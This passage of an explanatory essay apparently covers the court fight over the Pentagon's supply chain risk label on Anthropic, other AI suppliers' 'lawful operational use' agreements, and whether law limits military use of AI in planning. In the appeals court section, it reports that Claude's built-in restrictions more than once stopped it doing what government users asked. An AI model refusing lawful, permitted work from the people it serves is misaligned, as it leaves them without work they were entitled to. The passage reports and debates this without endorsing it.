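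The appeals court reached the opposite result under the broader 2018 law, which in the majority's view does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority accepted that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that DoD cannot keep using old versions indefinitely. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deception and subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

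The argument about updates is stronger than the one about a remote switch, because every new model depends on its maker's choices. But the same is true of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier in itself than other "black box" models. Hegseth's 30-day target increases this dependence, because adopting new versions faster means DoD relies on a supplier's latest training more often and has less time to find out what changed.

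Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that the judges relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words point to different threats. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse was writing.

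The designation under the 2018 law therefore seems to remain in force in December 2026. The lawsuits make little immediate difference to a staff officer, because neither court would force DoD to buy Claude. They matter more to the contractors that build planning tools. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

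### What the other suppliers accepted

On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. DoD's 1 May agreements for classified networks included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. DoD described all the agreements as "for lawful operational use". This wording suggests that the three companies accepted the principle Anthropic rejected, but it does not show what else their contracts contain.

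OpenAI may have kept some protection in another form, a "safety layer" that it reportedly agreed with DoD. It announced its deal within hours of DoD's break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the layer was "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, because he led a rival company that had just lost its largest military customer. It is still useful to distinguish contract terms from software limits, because a contract can allow every lawful use while software around the model blocks some requests, and a planner would notice only the software.

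Employees may disagree with their company's decision to accept. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic that OpenAI and Google employees filed in a personal capacity.

### Whether the law is enough of a limit

DoD argues that elected leaders, the law and the chain of command should limit what armed forces do, and that a software company should not add its own limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, supports this view for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The appeals court's majority agreed that the President and the Secretary must balance such risks.

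This argument is persuasive about who should decide. A supplier can change its policy without public debate or apply different policies to different models, and the officers affected may never see them. A commander is also accountable for the result in a way that a company is not. Anthropic's two limits would have done little to restrict the use of Claude for staff advice anyway, since neither would have stopped a headquarters from letting Claude choose its battle plan.

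The argument is weaker on whether existing law is sufficient. Amodei said of surveillance that Congress wrote existing law before AI changed what was possible, and his point also applies to planning. The law of war requires commanders to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, which restricts how they use AI in deciding on an attack. But it does not set an error rate for a chatbot's estimates or require anyone to test a tool that ranks plans. Congress has not filled that gap. DoD rules partly fill it, but the Barrier Removal Board can waive many of them.

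DoD could set its own limits without giving any supplier a veto. For example, it could forbid staffs from using a model to rank courses of action until someone has tested it for that purpose, and bar the board from waiving that rule. Without such a rule, a commander might defend the near bank because an untested model ranked it first. That may be a bad choice, but using the model this way is probably lawful, so an "any lawful use" contract would permit it.
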